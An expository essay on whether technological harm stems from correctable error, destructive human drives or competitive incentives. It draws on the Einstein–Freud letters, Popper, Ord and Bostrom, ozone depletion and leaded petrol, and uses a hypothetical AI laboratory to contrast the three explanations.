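# Is technological progress a corrective to human error or an expression of destructive drives?

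## What is the disagreement about?

Technology has brought longer lives and larger harvests, but also poison gas and nuclear weapons. People who fear what advanced technology may do next disagree about what causes the harm. Some blame ignorance, bad reasoning and poor rules, all of which people can correct. Others blame lasting human drives to dominate or destroy, and think that new tools serve those drives. A third group blames rivalry, which can push informed and decent people into an outcome they all regret. The dispute is much older than the computer, and it now affects which safeguards people think are worth having for artificial intelligence (AI).

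### The letters between Einstein and Freud

All three explanations appear in Albert Einstein and Sigmund Freud's *Why War?* (1932), a pair of letters dated July and September of that year. In 1931, a committee of the League of Nations, the body set up after the First World War to keep the peace, had proposed that intellectuals exchange public letters. Einstein chose Freud, the founder of psychoanalysis, and asked him whether there was any way to deliver mankind from war. According to Alain de Mijolla's encyclopedia entry *Why War?*, Freud told a colleague that he had finished a "tedious and sterile" discussion. The letters came out in Paris in March 1933, when Hitler was already in power, and Eran Rolnik's *Freud and Einstein* reports that Germany banned them.

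Einstein first proposes that nations set up, by consent, a legislative and judicial body to settle every conflict between them, and that each nation promise to obey its rulings. But he warns that a court that cannot enforce its verdicts will yield to outside pressure, so every nation would have to give up part of its sovereignty unconditionally. People had tried for a decade to reach something like this and had failed. Einstein does not doubt their sincerity, and he concludes that strong psychological factors stand in the way.

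Einstein then looks for those factors. He says that the governing class in every nation craves power and resists any limit on it, and that a small group who profit from arms encourage this craving. The majority stands to lose by war, but the minority gets its way because it controls the schools, the press and usually the Church. Einstein can explain why its propaganda works so well that men will die for it only by supposing that man has within him "a lust for hatred and destruction", which lies dormant in normal times and which leaders can easily rouse. He asks whether anyone could guide mental development so that people learn to resist it. He is not thinking mainly of the uneducated. In his experience, intellectuals yield most readily to mass suggestion, because they meet life on the printed page.

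Freud explicitly accepts nearly all of this. His reply begins with early human society, when the stronger man got his way. Weapons soon counted for more than muscle, and cleverness began to replace strength, but one side still fought to force the other to give up its claim. Law arose when several weak people combined against a strong one. For Freud law is therefore "the might of a community", still violent towards anyone who resists it, and it lasts only if the members form a permanent union and feel tied to one another. From this he reaches the same conclusion as Einstein, that only a central authority with the right to judge every conflict, and the power to enforce its judgments, could prevent war with certainty. The League had the form of such an authority but no power of its own, and Freud saw very little prospect that states would hand over theirs.

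Freud also agrees about the lust for destruction. He supposes that human instincts either preserve and unite or else destroy, and he traces the destructive ones to a death drive, a supposed tendency of living things to return to a lifeless state, which becomes aggression when it turns outward. He thinks it is useless to try to get rid of aggressive inclinations, but people can try to divert them so that they need not find an outlet in war. He puts his hope in emotional ties between people and in the slow growth of civilisation, which strengthens the intellect and turns aggression inward. He thinks a community that obeyed reason would be ideal but is probably Utopian. The more practicable methods are slow, and he compares them to mills that grind so slowly that people may starve before they get their flour.

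Einstein and Freud each considered both institutions and instincts. Einstein, who proposed a court, was the first to bring up the lust for destruction. Freud saw no way to remove that urge, but he named an institution that could restrain it and emotional ties that could work against it. Kirkus Reviews' notice of *Why War?*, a 2024 book by the historian Richard Overy, is therefore half right when it passes on the view that Freud "could see no effective way of inhibiting the urge to fight and destroy". Rolnik, who translated the letters into Hebrew, argues that Freud does not explain war by the death drive alone, and that he ends up sounding more hopeful than Einstein. Freud's letter supports the first claim, since he insists that people consent to war from many motives, some noble and some base. The second claim is more doubtful, because Freud says only that it "may not be Utopian" to expect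 culture and the dread of future wars to end war within a measurable time, and he admits that he cannot guess how.

Freud also writes, without developing the point, that as long as some countries are ready to destroy others without mercy, those others must arm. A country can arm for this reason without having any lust for destruction or being mistaken about anything.

### Three views and four questions

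The letters mix the three explanations, so the table applies the same four questions to each to keep them apart. In the table, domination means control that those subject to it cannot contest, whether over people or over nature.

| | Error view | Drive view | Incentive view |
|---|---|---|---|
| What causes the harm? | People do not know what their technology will do, reason badly about it, or work under rules that fail to catch mistakes. | People have a lasting drive to dominate or destroy, and technology serves it. | Each party expects to lose if it holds back while its rivals go on, though all would prefer that everyone held back. |
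| Would full information remove it? | Mostly yes. People who understood the danger would change course or mend the rules. | No. A well-informed aggressor does more damage. | Not by itself. All parties can know the danger exactly and still go on. |
| What would change it? | Research, testing, open criticism and better rules. | Restraining the people who act on the drive, diverting it, or changing the culture or character that feeds it. | An agreement that the parties can check and somebody can enforce, so that holding back stops being a sacrifice. |
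| What would count against the view? | People who understand the harm, have workable rules to hand, and carry on anyway. | Harm that stops as soon as people learn the facts, or as soon as their rivals stop. | A party that carries on after its rivals have verifiably stopped, or that never had any rivals. |

The error view covers much more than missing facts. The philosopher Karl Popper held an ambitious form of it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he traced totalitarian politics to mistaken philosophical beliefs, above all a flawed understanding of scientific method, and wanted to apply a better understanding of that method to politics. US war games during the Cold War revealed a more ordinary kind of error. Henry Powell's review *Richard Overy, 'Why War?'* recounts Overy's finding that misperception or temporary panic could have led to a nuclear strike,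 which means a war could have started without anyone wanting it.

*Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (John Herz, 1950) gives the classic description of the incentive view. Groups that live side by side with no authority above them fear attack, so they gather power. This frightens their neighbours, who prepare for the worst. No group can ever feel entirely secure, so they all keep gathering power. Information about how terrible a war would be does little to help, since everyone may know that already, but reliable evidence that the neighbours had stopped arming might.

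The incentive view and the error view can be hard to tell apart when a rule is missing. The cause is an error if nobody has thought of the rule or everybody has misjudged the need for it. If everybody sees the need but each party still gains by refusing to be the first to accept the rule, the cause is incentives, and explaining the need again will not help.

Kenneth Waltz's *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* rejects the assumption that an innate lust for power is enough to cause war by itself, though it could still be one cause among several. In an essay on the causes of war in The Wilson Quarterly, a historian goes further. He expects that few of his colleagues would side with the sociobiologists who call man "innately aggressive", and he points instead to the calculations of advantage and risk that statesmen make before a war. But calculation is compatible with all three views, since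 a statesman may calculate badly, calculate well because he fears a rival, or calculate coldly in order to dominate. Choosing between the views therefore depends on what he is trying to achieve, not on whether he calculates.

### What kind of drive?

Writers who blame destructive drives mean different things by "drive". Freud means a biological instinct at work in every living creature. If he is right, aggression should appear in every society, and a people without it would be strong evidence against him. He had heard of peoples who lived in plenty and knew neither coercion nor aggression, but said he could scarcely believe it and would be glad to hear more. His request for more evidence was fair, though his disbelief suggests that he would have needed very good evidence to be convinced.

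The philosopher Herbert Marcuse keeps Freud's idea of a destructive drive but argues, in his talk *Ecology and the Critique of Modern Society* (1979), that society governs the form the drive takes and can strengthen or weaken it. People adopt the needs that institutions offer or impose on them until those needs feel like their own. His earlier book *One-Dimensional Man* gives an economic reason for this, which is that advanced industrial society grows richer and makes life easier for more people as it perpetuates the danger of war. On this view, destructiveness is a historical form of culture, so it should vary between kinds of society, and a different society could have much less of it.

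The drive can also be a moral fault, such as pride or greed. People have to answer for such a fault because they could have resisted it, but not for merely having an instinct. The best-known version of this view is the Christian doctrine of sin, which the British historian Herbert Butterfield held. Matt Andersen, writing on the Journal of the History of Ideas blog, stresses that Butterfield took from the Bible both that human beings sin and that they can be redeemed. Butterfield therefore thought that vice limited what states could achieve together but did not excuse accepting selfishness as normal.

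These versions can overlap. Freud expects civilisation to reshape the instincts over long ages, and Marcuse still locates the primary drives in individuals. But evidence against one version may not count against another. For example, the discovery of a peaceful people would count against Freud's version but lend some support to Marcuse's.

### Arming a drive and expressing it

Another question is how technology relates to the destructive drive. One possible claim is that people already want to dominate or destroy, and better tools only let them do so on a larger scale. Freud's story about weapons fits this claim, because the purpose of the fight stays the same while the means improve. The same tool might do no harm in the hands of someone with peaceful aims.

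The claim that technology expresses the destructive drive is stronger. It means that the drive influenced what people chose to build and how they built it, and that this influence remains in the technology whoever owns it. Marcuse comes close to this view. He thinks that destruction is inherent in production, and that violence finds an outlet in "the use and abuse of machine power". He mentions the arms industry, the spread of nuclear installations, and the search for new energy that poisons the environment.

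His examples show that destruction and production go together, but not that a drive brought them together. A firm may poison a river because nobody has measured the poison, or because cleaning the water would cost more than its competitors pay. The stronger claim needs cases in which builders chose the more destructive or more controlling of two designs that were equally cheap and equally good for the declared purpose. Such cases may exist, but a list of harmful industries does not supply them. The remedy also depends on how technology relates to the drive. If technology merely makes a destructive drive more powerful, it may be enough to control who gets hold of it. If technology expresses the drive, the problem will continue under new owners, and people would have to look at the designs and the aims behind them.

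### Diagnosis and remedy

In his earlier book *Man, the State, and War*, Waltz sensibly observes that every attempt to relieve a condition implies some idea of its causes. But the cause does not settle the remedy, so errors do not necessarily call for education, rivalry for treaties, or drives for resignation. An institution can restrain a drive without curing it. Freud thought aggression ineradicable but still regarded a world authority backed by force as the one sure way to end war. Butterfield believed in sin and, as Andersen reports, sympathised with the aims of the League of Nations.

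People may hold on to an error for decades, even when it is easy to refute, because their income or reputation depends on it. Einstein thought intellectuals were the most open to mass suggestion, though he offered only his own experience as evidence. If he was right, more education will not be much of a defence against mass suggestion.

A successful remedy also does not prove the diagnosis. If states had given Einstein's court an army and wars had ceased, the court might have talked governments out of a misjudgment, held down governments that wanted conquest, or spared frightened governments the need to arm. The peace would have looked much the same in each case. A diagnosis does help predict how a remedy will fail. A court meant to correct mistakes fails if it lacks good information, and one meant to end an arms race fails if a powerful state stays outside it. If the trouble is a craving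 for power, the danger lies in who runs the court, since its posts will attract the people it exists to restrain. Freud saw this problem inside every state, where some rulers try to set themselves above the prohibitions that apply to everyone else.

### Existential risk

A failed remedy matters more when people cannot recover from the failure. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of what humanity could become. People could survive such a loss, as in a collapse from which civilisation never recovers or a worldwide tyranny that nobody can ever overthrow. The First World War killed millions of people but was not an existential catastrophe, because the survivors could rebuild.

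Einstein and Freud come close to this idea but don't quite state it. Einstein writes that modern science has made war a matter of life and death for civilisation as he knew it, and Freud writes that a future war might exterminate one or both sides. Other nations and civilisations could survive either event. Freud does mention the extinction of the whole human race, but in an odd aside suggesting that civilisation may be causing it by impairing the sexual function. His evidence was that "highly cultivated" people were multiplying more slowly than others, which doesn't show that the species was dying out.

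The possibility of extinction is a problem for anyone who relies on correction, because people usually find their mistakes by making them, and nobody can learn from an extinction. Someone who holds the error view must therefore explain how people will find the fatal mistake beforehand, from small accidents, tests or theory. On the drive view, the pressing question becomes how many people would have to want destruction, if a few of them could bring it about. The incentive view may offer slightly more hope. Rivals who all believed their race would end in extinction would have a strong reason to agree on a halt, since the winner would gain nothing, unlike in an ordinary race, but they may not all believe it.

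### One laboratory, three readings

Imagine a laboratory that builds the most capable AI systems of its day. Its director says in public that the next system may pose an existential risk. The laboratory goes on building it. (The motives of real developers are a matter for evidence, and an invented case cannot settle them.)

On the error view, the director has misunderstood something. Perhaps she talks about "risk" without having worked out what it implies, or trusts safety tests that would miss the important fault, and no rule requires her to let an outsider check. On the drive view, she wants to be the person who controls the most powerful machine in the world, and the warning doesn't trouble her much because the danger is also a measure of the power. On the incentive view, she would gladly stop if the others did. She expects a less careful rival to build the system within months, and concludes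 that she would lose her influence by stopping and make nobody safer.

If someone asks her, she will probably give the last of these explanations. It may be true, but it may also be what an ambitious person tells herself, or an honest misjudgment of how close the rivals are. Asking what she would do if circumstances changed is more informative. If she stops after an outside team demonstrates the flaw in her safety tests, error probably explains why she had continued. If every rival halts and inspectors confirm it, a director who was only afraid of rivals should stop as well. If she looks for new reasons to continue, the drive view becomes more plausible. If she refuses to let an equally careful public body take over the whole project, with the same staff on the same pay, that would suggest she valued control for its own sake, though she might also sincerely, and wrongly, doubt that the public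 body was as careful as she is.

Several readings of her motives can be true at once, and different ones can be true of her investors and engineers. Freud reminded Einstein that the physicist Georg Christoph Lichtenberg had proposed arranging motives like the thirty-two winds on a compass, with names such as "bread-bread-fame". An engineer at the laboratory might work mostly for a living and partly for fame (bread-bread-fame), while its director might work mostly for fame (fame-fame-bread). A verified halt by the rivals could then be enough to persuade the engineer to stop, but not the director.

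## Why might better reasoning and better rules be enough?

If the laboratory's director keeps building only because she trusts a bad safety test, a better test would stop her, and nobody would need a theory of her character. People who hold the error view think most of the harm done with technology comes from mistakes like hers. They have to believe that most people, even if they are not good, usually do not want the damage they cause, and that a society can discover the damage and act on what it finds.

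### Knowledge as the remedy

Francis Bacon, an English lawyer and statesman, gave this view its starting point in *Novum Organum* (1620), his plan for a science based on experiment. He wrote that human knowledge and human power come to the same thing, because a person who does not know the cause cannot produce the effect. He also listed the "idols" of the mind, habits of error such as seeing more order in nature than there is, and proposed a method to guard against them. He acknowledged that people can use the arts for wicked ends, but answered that the same is true of courage, strength, wealth and light itself. He wrote that "sound reason and true religion" will govern the use of power over nature once mankind has it, but he gave no argument for this important claim.

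The Marquis de Condorcet, a mathematician who sat in the French revolutionary parliament, claimed in his *Sketch for a Historical Picture of the Progress of the Human Mind* (1795) that errors in politics and morals rest on errors in philosophy, which are themselves connected with errors about nature. If he was right, cruelty comes from mistaken beliefs about the world, and schools will eventually cure it. Condorcet wrote the book while hiding from a government whose leading figure, Robespierre, was a devoted reader of philosophy, and he died in prison before it was published.

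In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) and *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper recommended what he called piecemeal social engineering. A reformer changes one institution at a time, compares the results with what he expected, and avoids reforms too large for him to tell which part caused which effect. If a small change does harm, he can usually undo it. People who remake a whole society at once learn very little from the result, and they tend to silence those who could tell them what is going wrong.

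Popper applied the same thinking to rulers. He asked how to arrange institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers cannot do too much damage, rather than who should rule. He saw elections mainly as a way to remove a government without bloodshed. This can work even if nobody in power is wise or kind, which makes Popper's version much harder to refute than Condorcet's. But it still requires enough people outside the government to want to remove it.

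The physicist David Deutsch, who takes much of his philosophy from Popper, makes a far bolder claim in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), that "all evils are caused by insufficient knowledge". He argues that if no law of nature forbids a change to the world, only ignorance of how to bring it about stands in the way. No law of nature forbids preventing children's deaths from malaria, so on this view children die of it only for as long as people lack the knowledge to prevent it.

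David Deutsch's claim that all evils are caused by insufficient knowledge works if "knowledge" covers everything that might be missing, including knowledge of how to make a tyrant stop. But then it is hard to see what could count against the claim. Suppose the managers of a factory understand what it does to the river and own a filter, but leave it switched off. Deutsch can say, perhaps rightly, that they lack moral knowledge, or that their neighbours don't know how to make them switch it on. But a claim that fits every case doesn't help anyone decide whether to pay for chemists or inspectors. It should also make a follower of Popper uneasy, because Popper wanted theories that could be proved wrong.

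In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), the psychologist Steven Pinker reports that average life expectancy worldwide rose from about 30 years in the eighteenth century to a little over 70 in 2015. He credits sanitation, vaccines, better farming and the habit of treating misery as a problem to solve. He does not think progress is automatic. Like Deutsch, he expects each solution to create new problems, which people then have to solve.

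Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, accepts most of this history and is much more worried by it. In *The Precipice* (2020) he argues that humanity's power has outgrown its wisdom. Since the first atomic explosion, in July 1945, people have been acquiring the means to destroy their own future, while their foresight, patience and institutions have improved slowly. He notes that the international body responsible for the ban on biological weapons had a smaller annual budget than an average McDonald's restaurant. Ord judges the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years to be about one in six, and the chance of one from natural causes about one in ten thousand, though these are personal estimates rather than measurements. If the risk were one in six and stayed there every century, humanity would have about a 16 per cent chance of getting through ten centuries, or (5/6)^10.

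Popper had rejected a diagnosis much like Ord's. In a 1956 lecture, he disagreed with the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who thought that people's cleverness had outrun their morals. Popper replied that people are good, "perhaps a little too good", but also a little stupid. Ord's "wisdom" includes both knowing what a technology will do, which research can improve, and caring enough about future people to hold back, which is not obviously a matter of knowledge.

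### How correction works

People correct errors by noticing harm, finding its cause and changing what they do. In 1954 two Comet jet airliners broke up in the air within three months, killing everyone on board. British investigators put the fuselage of another Comet in a tank of water and raised and lowered the pressure inside it to imitate thousands of flights, until the metal cracked near the corner of an opening in the cabin. Repeated flights had weakened the metal. Manufacturers changed their designs in response, which made later passengers safer.

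Better reasoning and better rules can correct an error only if three conditions hold. Somebody must notice the harm in time. Enough people must survive to make the correction, though the victims need not be among them. The people who can change the practice must also want to. The third condition was not in doubt for the Comet airliner, because its makers strongly wanted to prevent crashes.

### The ozone layer

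Ozone depletion, a worldwide harm that international rules are now correcting, began with a safety measure. Refrigerators in the 1920s used gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison a household if they leaked. Thomas Midgley, an American industrial chemist, replaced them with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which neither burn nor poison. He demonstrated this in 1930 by inhaling the gas and blowing out a candle with it.

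In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, warned in *Nature* that CFCs could destroy ozone in the stratosphere. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops. CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground, so they drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine. A chlorine atom removes an oxygen atom from ozone (Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂), loses it to a free oxygen atom (ClO + O → Cl + O₂), and can then repeat the cycle. One chlorine atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules. Molina and Rowland worked this out from the chemistry before anyone had observed any loss of ozone.

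The United States banned most CFC aerosol sprays in 1978, but other uses of CFCs grew. In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over their Halley station in Antarctica was thinning dramatically every spring. NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* gives the lowest reading for each year in Dobson units, which measure how much ozone lies overhead. Before 1979 scientists had never recorded less than 220. The lowest reading was 194 in 1979, 154 in 1983, 124 in 1985 and 73 on 30 September 1994.

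Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in 1987. At first it only required industrial countries to halve their CFC use by the end of the century. The members tightened it in 1990 and again in 1992, when rich countries agreed to end CFC production by 1996. Every state has since ratified it, and the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty, reports that countries have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances.

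The ozone layer is taking much longer to recover than governments took to act, because CFCs stay in the air for decades. If current policies continue, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, according to the official 2022 assessment cited in the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) lists the next assessment's executive summary as published and the full report as due at the end of 2026. Researchers cited in The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) expect the hole to recover later, by the 2070s.

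The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to its recovery. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, while the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. The Ozone Secretariat attributes the difference mainly to an unusually strong ring of winds around Antarctica, which trapped the cold air in which ozone breaks down. The amount of ozone-destroying chemicals is steadier evidence. WMO reports that it has fallen by about a third in the Antarctic stratosphere since about 2000, measured against the level before the hole. The Pulse of NH quotes Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research, as saying that the 2026 hole could have been one to two million square miles larger if the chemicals had still been at their 2000 peak.

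### Why it worked

People noticed the harm in time, partly by luck. British scientists had been measuring ozone at Halley since the 1950s, long before anyone urgently needed the data. An American satellite also recorded very low values, but its software flagged them as probable errors, and scientists were still checking them when the British paper came out. The 1974 warning was right about the danger but predicted a gradual thinning rather than a hole. It got governments worried, and the measurements later showed them where the damage was and how fast it was growing.

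Measurement has also helped to enforce the treaty. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned CFC, had been rising since about 2012. A year later, others traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. The rules also contain a mistake that took much longer to notice. They exempt ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw material, or feedstock, for other products. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, explain that the exemption was based on the assumption that only 0.5 per cent of the amount produced would escape. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) confirms that more escapes than expected, and Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that feedstock emissions and space debris together could delay the ozone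 layer's recovery by up to a decade.

A defender of the error view can fairly count this as a success in progress. Scientists found a wrong number in the rules, and governments can change the rules. But finding such errors requires continued monitoring. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) relays WMO's warning that the ability to track the recovery is disappearing. In November 2026, the treaty's members agreed on US$695 million to help developing countries comply over the next three years, but they could not agree on how to run new monitoring stations, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

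People survived because the damage built up slowly, and this too was partly luck. Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, pointed out in his Nobel lecture that bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine. If industry had used bromine instead of chlorine in its refrigerants, he said, there would have been a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere and in all seasons during the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to identify the problem.

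The most instructive part of the Montreal Protocol is why companies and governments were willing to act. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, promised in 1975 to stop if reputable evidence showed a danger to health. In 1988, with substitutes in development, it announced that it would. Governments had little reason to wait for one another. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, cites US Environmental Protection Agency estimates that the treaty would cost the United States about $21 billion. Even if no other country took part, the agency expected Americans to gain about $1.4 trillion, mostly from cancers avoided. Poorer countries had less to gain and received a fund to help them pay. Rivalry therefore had little influence, and nobody wanted more ultraviolet light. Montreal is good evidence that people will correct a worldwide error when doing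 so is cheap and popular, but much weaker evidence that they will stop harms that are highly profitable.

### When there is no second attempt

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Existential Risks* (2002) that trial and error, which worked for airliners and for ozone, cannot deal with extinction, because nobody would be left to learn from it. He adds that people's habits and institutions developed in response to smaller dangers, so they may be badly suited to this one. Humanity's survival so far is also less reassuring than it looks, because anyone able to look back would find that the species had survived, whether it had been safe or merely lucky.

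Bostrom's first repair is foresight: people have to identify the danger before it happens and make the sacrifices needed to prevent it. Molina and Rowland's paper is an encouraging precedent, but they were studying a product that factories had been selling for decades. Popper had a general argument against going much further than this. He argued that nobody can predict the course of history, because it depends on future discoveries, and knowing a discovery in advance would mean having already made it. Umbau's *Philosophy Against the Present*, an essay critical of longtermism (the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions), presents similar objections from two of Popper's recent admirers. Vaden Masrani objects that longtermists put numbers on risks for which they have no data. Ben Chugg argues that people who neglect present problems for distant ones get no feedback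 on their efforts, and so give up the means of making progress.

They are right that a probability without data is not worth much. But they recommend the one method that cannot work if Bostrom is right about the danger. Being unable to predict every discovery also doesn't justify ignoring the likely effects of a machine that is already being designed. Small accidents and tests provide some feedback too, as long as the small accidents resemble the large one.

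Safety margins are meant to allow for what people fail to foresee. In March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers were among the best physicists in the world, but they expected an explosion of about 6 megatons and got 15. They had made a mistake in the theory, not the arithmetic, by assuming that a common form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat.

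Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg show what such mistakes do to a calculation in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). When experts say that a disaster is very unlikely, their figure holds only if their argument is sound. The full probability is

P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose experts put the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. Suppose also that one in a thousand arguments of this quality contains a serious flaw, and that if theirs does, the chance of disaster is one in a thousand. The possibility that the experts are wrong then adds a risk of one in a million, which makes the total about a thousand times their estimate. Calculating that estimate more precisely won't help. A safety margin wide enough to allow for a bad theory might, but margins take money and time, and the people who pay for them rarely see the benefit.

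Bostrom's other proposal, known as differential technological development, is to speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones. For example, it would be better to have good vaccines and sensors for new diseases before such diseases become easy to make. Bostrom thinks that people will eventually develop every important capability unless research more or less stops, so the order of arrival may be the only thing anyone can change. Umbau objects that this makes progress look unstoppable. The objection is fair, but the proposal does not need such a strong premise. Blocking a dangerous technology permanently would be better, but delaying it is still useful if someone uses the time to build a defence.

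A more practical difficulty is telling protective technologies from harmful ones. In 1930, someone who wanted to speed up protective technologies would have put CFCs near the top of the list. They replaced the poisonous gases used in kitchen refrigerators, and Midgley had put out a candle with one to show that it didn't burn. The damage to the ozone layer was discovered decades later. Differential development therefore still needs monitoring and a way to withdraw technologies that turn out badly. It also requires that the people who decide what gets developed first want to prioritize protective technologies.

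### Can a society lose what it has learned?

Jean-Jacques Rousseau thought that progress might damage this kind of good will. In 1750 he won the Academy of Dijon's prize for an essay on whether the revival of the sciences and arts had purified morals. His *Discourse on the Sciences and Arts* argued that souls had grown corrupt as the sciences and arts advanced. His historical evidence is weak. He picks out learned peoples, such as the Greeks and the Romans, who fell to rougher ones, and treats defeat in war as proof of vice. The mechanism he suggests deserves more attention. A society that admires cleverness, he says, stops asking whether a man is honest and asks whether he has talent. In his *Discourse on the Origin of Inequality* (1755) he adds that people who live together start to compare themselves and want to be seen as superior. Better tools give them more to compete with. If he is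 right, technical progress can create harmful wants even as people learn more.

The philosopher John Gray makes a simpler objection in *Straw Dogs* (2002). Knowledge accumulates because students can start from a textbook instead of repeating four centuries of experiments. Ethics and politics don't accumulate this way, because one generation can gain a freedom or a restraint and the next can lose it while keeping all the science. Science increases human power whatever people use it for, so Gray expects it to magnify their faults as well as their achievements.

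Pinker points to practices that have disappeared. Governments no longer routinely sacrifice captives to the gods, break criminals on the wheel or burn heretics. Slavery was legal in most of the world for most of recorded history, but no country's law has permitted it since Mauritania abolished it in 1981. Pinker also cites figures for violence and war, which other scholars dispute, but this part of his case doesn't depend on them. He argues that laws, courts, free newspapers and international bodies preserve moral lessons much as textbooks preserve chemistry, so each generation need not relearn that slavery is wrong. He does not claim that human nature has improved.

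Gray replies that institutions can fail too, and his usual example is torture. After the September 2001 attacks, the United States, a democracy with independent courts and a free press, waterboarded prisoners, although it had ratified the convention against torture in 1994. The armed group Islamic State went further in 2014, when it enslaved thousands of Yazidi women and children in Iraq and defended the practice in its magazine. Reviewing *Enlightenment Now* in the *New Statesman*, Gray also accused Pinker of crediting the Enlightenment with everything good in the modern age but blaming it for none of the age's crimes, though educated people had developed the racial theories of the nineteenth century and called them science.

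Both examples only partly support Gray. American officials gave waterboarding a milder name and asked lawyers to argue that it was not torture, which they probably would not have done if the rule against torture had lost all its force. A later president banned the practice in 2009. Islamic State lost its territory within a few years, and no government copied its law on slaves. Gray has shown that moral gains can be lost, but not that they are lost as easily as they are won. That is enough for Pinker's argument about ordinary harms, since a society that sometimes slips back can still improve over a century. But one lapse by one powerful state may be enough to cause an existential catastrophe, however good the long-run average.

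### Politics and history

Several critics say that people who study existential risk write as if nobody in particular had caused it. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, whose criticism Umbau summarises, want researchers to stop looking for single spectacular hazards and study the processes that together make extinction more likely. They write that a field looking for one hazard that kills everybody "will end up writing science fiction". They also ask whose vision of the future the researchers are protecting, and warn that people could use the prevention of a catastrophe to justify violence or drastic limits on freedom. The book *Calamity Theory* goes further, arguing that reducing existential risk makes sense only when people confront concrete suffering from colonialism, racism, economic oppression and the like. It proposes new forms of democracy as the remedy, not a technical fix.

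In *Is "longtermism" the cure or the sickness?*, the philosopher Rupert Read uses Kemp's phrase "agents of doom" for the militaries, fossil fuel companies and technology firms that produce most of the danger. He says that researchers pay too little attention to these groups, and that some researchers take money from the industry they should be examining. He suggests that people may need to deliberately reduce their technological power.

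In *The penalty of Adams*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković (2026) answers another critic, the journalist Adam Becker, by pointing out that no future is possible unless people manage existential risks. That is true, and it is a good answer to anyone who thinks the field should not exist. It does not answer Read and Kemp, who say that the field has misidentified the causes of these risks, because the importance of a danger is no evidence that anyone has understood it.

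A better reply is that the field has begun to absorb the criticism. Ord treats war between great powers as raising many other risks, and Kemp himself has worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Political history also cannot replace technical work. Governments had nothing to negotiate about until somebody knew what chlorine does in the stratosphere, and no study of colonialism would have revealed that. Even so, the critics are right that the error view tends to be written as if "humanity" were the one acting. Particular governments built the hydrogen bomb for their own reasons, and advice addressed to humanity may reach none of the people who can act on it.

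Ord attributes nearly all of the one-in-six chance of catastrophe to human activity, and only a one-in-ten-thousand chance to nature. If he is right, giving up dangerous technology looks like the safest course, which supports Read's position. Ord would answer that people who renounced technology for good would throw away most of what humanity could become, which is by definition an existential catastrophe. Whether that is so depends on how much they gave up. But giving up technology could also leave Read's small farms vulnerable, because they would presumably still have neighbours, some of whom might keep their armies.

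### What knowledge cannot supply

CFCs were Midgley's second great success. In 1921 he had found that a lead compound stopped car engines from knocking. He knew that alcohol would do the same, but no company could patent alcohol. In 1924 several workers who made the lead additive went mad and died. The following year the physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that exhaust from leaded petrol would slowly poison the public. Companies kept selling leaded petrol until 2021, when Algeria became the last country to stop.

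A defender of the error view can correctly say that in 1925 nobody had proved that small doses of lead did harm. But for about four decades much of the research came from Robert Kehoe, a scientist paid by the lead industry, who maintained that the lead in people's bodies was natural and harmless. When the geochemist Clair Patterson showed in 1965 that it was neither, he lost industry funding. The knowledge was missing because the people best placed to find the error had good reasons not to look for it.

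The same kind of chemistry led to a treaty on ozone thirteen years after the first warning, largely because most of those who could act came to want the same thing. Henderson's warning was no less clear than Molina and Rowland's, but the men who ignored it wanted to sell petrol. As far as anyone knows, they did not want to poison anybody, though someone who did could have used the warning to do so.

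## Is there a human drive toward death, and does technology serve it?

Freud came to believe that everyone has a wish to destroy, and that it comes from the death drive. If he was right, better information about lead or ozone would not remove the main cause of harm. His letter to Einstein only summarised the theory, which he had argued for in two earlier books, starting from the case of soldiers who could not stop dreaming about the war.

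### From nightmares to a death drive

Freud had long held that the mind tries to keep tension low, that people feel the release of tension as pleasure, and that dreams fulfil wishes. Freud (1922) admitted in *Beyond the Pleasure Principle*, first published in German in 1920, that the First World War had produced a great many patients whose dreams did not fit this theory. These men dreamed that they were back in the disaster they had survived, and woke in fresh terror. By day they seemed to avoid the memory. If dreams fulfil wishes, they should have dreamed of being well again.

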